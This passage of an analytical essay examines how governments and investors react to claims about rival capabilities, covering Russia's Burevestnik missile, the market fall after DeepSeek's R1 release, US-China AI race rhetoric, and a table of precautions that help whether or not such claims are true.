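The United States at first did very little in response to Putin's speech. In March 2018 Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, told reporters that the new weapons were years away and that he did not see them changing the military balance. Doing little would have been a good decision even if Mattis had been wrong about the timing, because Russia could already destroy American cities without the new weapons.

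In CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, Patrycja Bazylczyk and Hannah Freeman make the same argument about the 14,000-kilometre flight, saying that Russia can already carry out the same attack with its existing missiles. They accept that cruise missiles are hard to stop, because ground radar can detect a low-flying one only from about 40 kilometres away, which leaves a little over two minutes of warning. Fabian Hoffmann of the University of Oslo called the Burevestnik "useless and superfluous", according to Euronews' *NATO raises alarm as Russia finalises nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile* (2025).

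NATO's intelligence staff were more worried. According to Euronews, their classified assessment, seen by the German newspaper Die Welt, warns that the missile could go around NATO's air defences through the south or the polar regions, where there are few sensors, and that a fully operational Burevestnik would be very hard to deal with. That is a fair point about Europe's air defences, but it depends on the missile working reliably. Euronews goes too far in reporting that Russia has finished developing it, since Putin was still describing the work as incomplete six months later.

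The two views are compatible because a new weapon can make air defence harder without making nuclear war more attractive to Russia, since NATO could still retaliate. NATO publicly relied on this ability to retaliate. Its secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in November 2025 that there was "no need to panic", according to Reuters' *NATO's Rutte says nuclear drills showed alliance has strong deterrent* (2025).

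President Trump's reaction was less steady. DW's *Russia says it has tested nuclear-powered missile* (2025) reported that he was at first unimpressed. On 30 October, four days after Gerasimov's announcement, he said that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons. Bazylczyk and Freeman describe this as a response to the Burevestnik, but Trump referred more generally to other countries' testing, and Russia had announced its Poseidon test in the meantime. His energy secretary soon explained that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

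Within a week of Trump's announcement, the Russian defence minister, Andrei Belousov, proposed immediate preparations for full-scale nuclear tests on Novaya Zemlya, according to Ukrinform's *Rutte*. RBC-Ukraine reported that Putin told officials to look into the idea. Trump's announcement did not protect the United States from the missile, and it gave Russia a reason to consider a step that would make everyone less safe.

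A programme or budget that the Burevestnik changed is harder to find. Trump ordered the obvious candidate, the Golden Dome missile shield over the United States, in January 2025, nine months before the long flight. Legis1 puts its cost at $185 billion. Officials justify it by the whole range of ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, as *Written Statement ASD Berkowitz* does. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, a Pentagon official said that the country had no defence against cruise missiles, but that was already true of ordinary ones.

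The long flight did not make missile defence funding secure either. The administration asked for $17.5 billion for 2027, about 97% of it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The general in charge warned in August 2026 that this reliance on reconciliation put the programme in danger, according to Defense One's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026). The Burevestnik may have strengthened the argument for missile defence, but no public evidence shows that it changed a budget.

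American missile defence plans may influence Russia's weapons more than the weapons influence those plans. A month before the flight, Putin said that Russia would respond to Golden Dome's planned space-based interceptors. But Bazylczyk and Freeman doubt that American defences are the real cause of Russia's new weapons, noting that Putin said in 2001 that such defences did not threaten Russia. They think he uses the missile to frighten Americans out of policies he dislikes, such as arming Ukraine. If so, visible alarm would reward him whether or not the missile works.

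### What investors did about DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Investors had noticed DeepSeek's low training cost and worried that AI companies would need far fewer chips.

DeepSeek's narrow claim about its final training run was probably true. The mistake was to infer from cheaper training that demand for chips would fall. When a technology gets cheaper, people often use so much more of it that total spending rises. In the following two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases in their spending on data centres and equipment, and Meta and Microsoft kept to their spending plans. Nvidia's shares had more than recovered by the summer, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion.

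Even so, the fall may have been reasonable. If investors thought cheap AI would halve Nvidia's value, a 17% drop meant they had raised the probability of this by about 34 percentage points. That was too much in hindsight, but DeepSeek's results were a surprise and nobody knew how the big buyers would react. Investors who sold on Monday could also buy the shares back on Tuesday, when they rose by almost 9%, whereas a government that starts building missiles cannot reverse that decision so quickly.

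Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek's app from government devices because of where users' data might go. They could do this without first settling whether the model had cost $5.6 million to train.

### How governments use claims about who is ahead

Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" on the day of the market fall. American companies and officials soon used it to argue for conflicting policies. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek made chip export controls more important. OpenAI told the White House in March that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and asked for protection from state AI laws and the right to train on copyrighted material. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said in June that China was perhaps three to six months behind, and argued that overly strict export controls would hand the world market to Chinese chipmakers.

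All three could agree on the size of the gap and still disagree about what to do. The claim that China was catching up mostly made each policy seem more urgent, without showing which one would work. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip, which was much better than those it could sell there before. That same week he signed an order against state AI laws that he considered a burden on American companies in the race. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was again defending export controls while presenting its estimate of the American lead.

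Beijing has used the American lead as a reason to speed up, much as Washington has used Chinese progress. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that China must recognise its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts, and called for self-reliance in chips and software. In its proposals for the 2026–2030 economic plan, the party promised "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. American export controls had given Chinese leaders good reason to pursue these goals, whatever the exact size of the gap.

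A 2022 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on arms races cites a warning from the AI expert Missy Cummings that a country could easily fake progress in AI and that its rivals might then spend heavily to copy something that did not exist. The article also treated talk of an "AI gap" with China as exaggerated, a view that has held up less well because Chinese models are now only months behind by most measures. A government can reject an exaggerated claim about a rival and still underestimate how quickly the rival will improve, as the CIA did with the Soviet bomb.

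More alarming claims are coming. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce. A country with a lead in AI might then build enough weapons to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. The forecast covers factories as well as software, and nobody can test it now. But a government that believed its rival was close to such a lead would have a strong reason to act before it was sure.

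### Precautions that help either way

When the possible loss is enormous, *R* should include the risk that the response itself leads to disaster. Otherwise, under the simple rule, even a 1% chance of losing everything to a rival's AI can seem to justify a desperate response. An attack on the rival's data centre, for example, might start a war between nuclear powers. A government should therefore begin with responses that it would not regret if the claim were false.

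| Response | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Better security for AI labs and public networks | Makes theft and AI-assisted attacks harder | Still stops ordinary spies and criminals |
| Testing one's own models and any of the rival's that are available | Gives a better idea of the gap | Helps to expose the false claim |
| A channel for talking about incidents | Lets officials ask before they react | Prevents a false alarm from growing |
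| Racing to build a stronger system | May close the gap | Wastes money and makes the rival speed up |
| Dropping safety tests to save time | Saves time but adds a danger of its own | Adds the danger for nothing |
| Sabotaging the rival's project | May delay it, at the risk of war | Starts a conflict over nothing |

Security is the best place to start because it protects against many threats. A government may hear dozens of worrying AI claims in a year, and it cannot respond to each one separately. If one security improvement helps against the threats described in twenty of them, each claim has to justify only a small part of the cost. People who want to race need security too, since a rival can steal an unprotected lead. Moving early to new encryption standards is a similar precaution, because organisations will have to move eventually.

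A channel for incidents needs people at both ends who will use it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. An AI channel would have to reach not only diplomats but also the people who would notice a strange cyberattack in the middle of the night.

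The case for racing is strongest if a rival is about to gain a decisive and lasting advantage, because waiting for proof could then mean losing. Even so, dropping safety tests is a poor way to go faster, because a lab that releases a dangerous model harms its own country first. Adding computing power is easier to justify, and governments can buy some of it by preparing sites and power supplies that they can leave unused, much as Kennedy bought factory capacity. They should also decide beforehand what evidence would make them stop, which the United States did not do in 1961.

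Sabotage requires far more confidence than the other responses, and even a unanimous judgment can be wrong. In early 1960, every American intelligence agency expected the Soviet Union to have at least 140 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. There turned out to be about half a dozen launch pads. A president who was willing to attack the missiles only if every agency agreed could still have acted on a false estimate.
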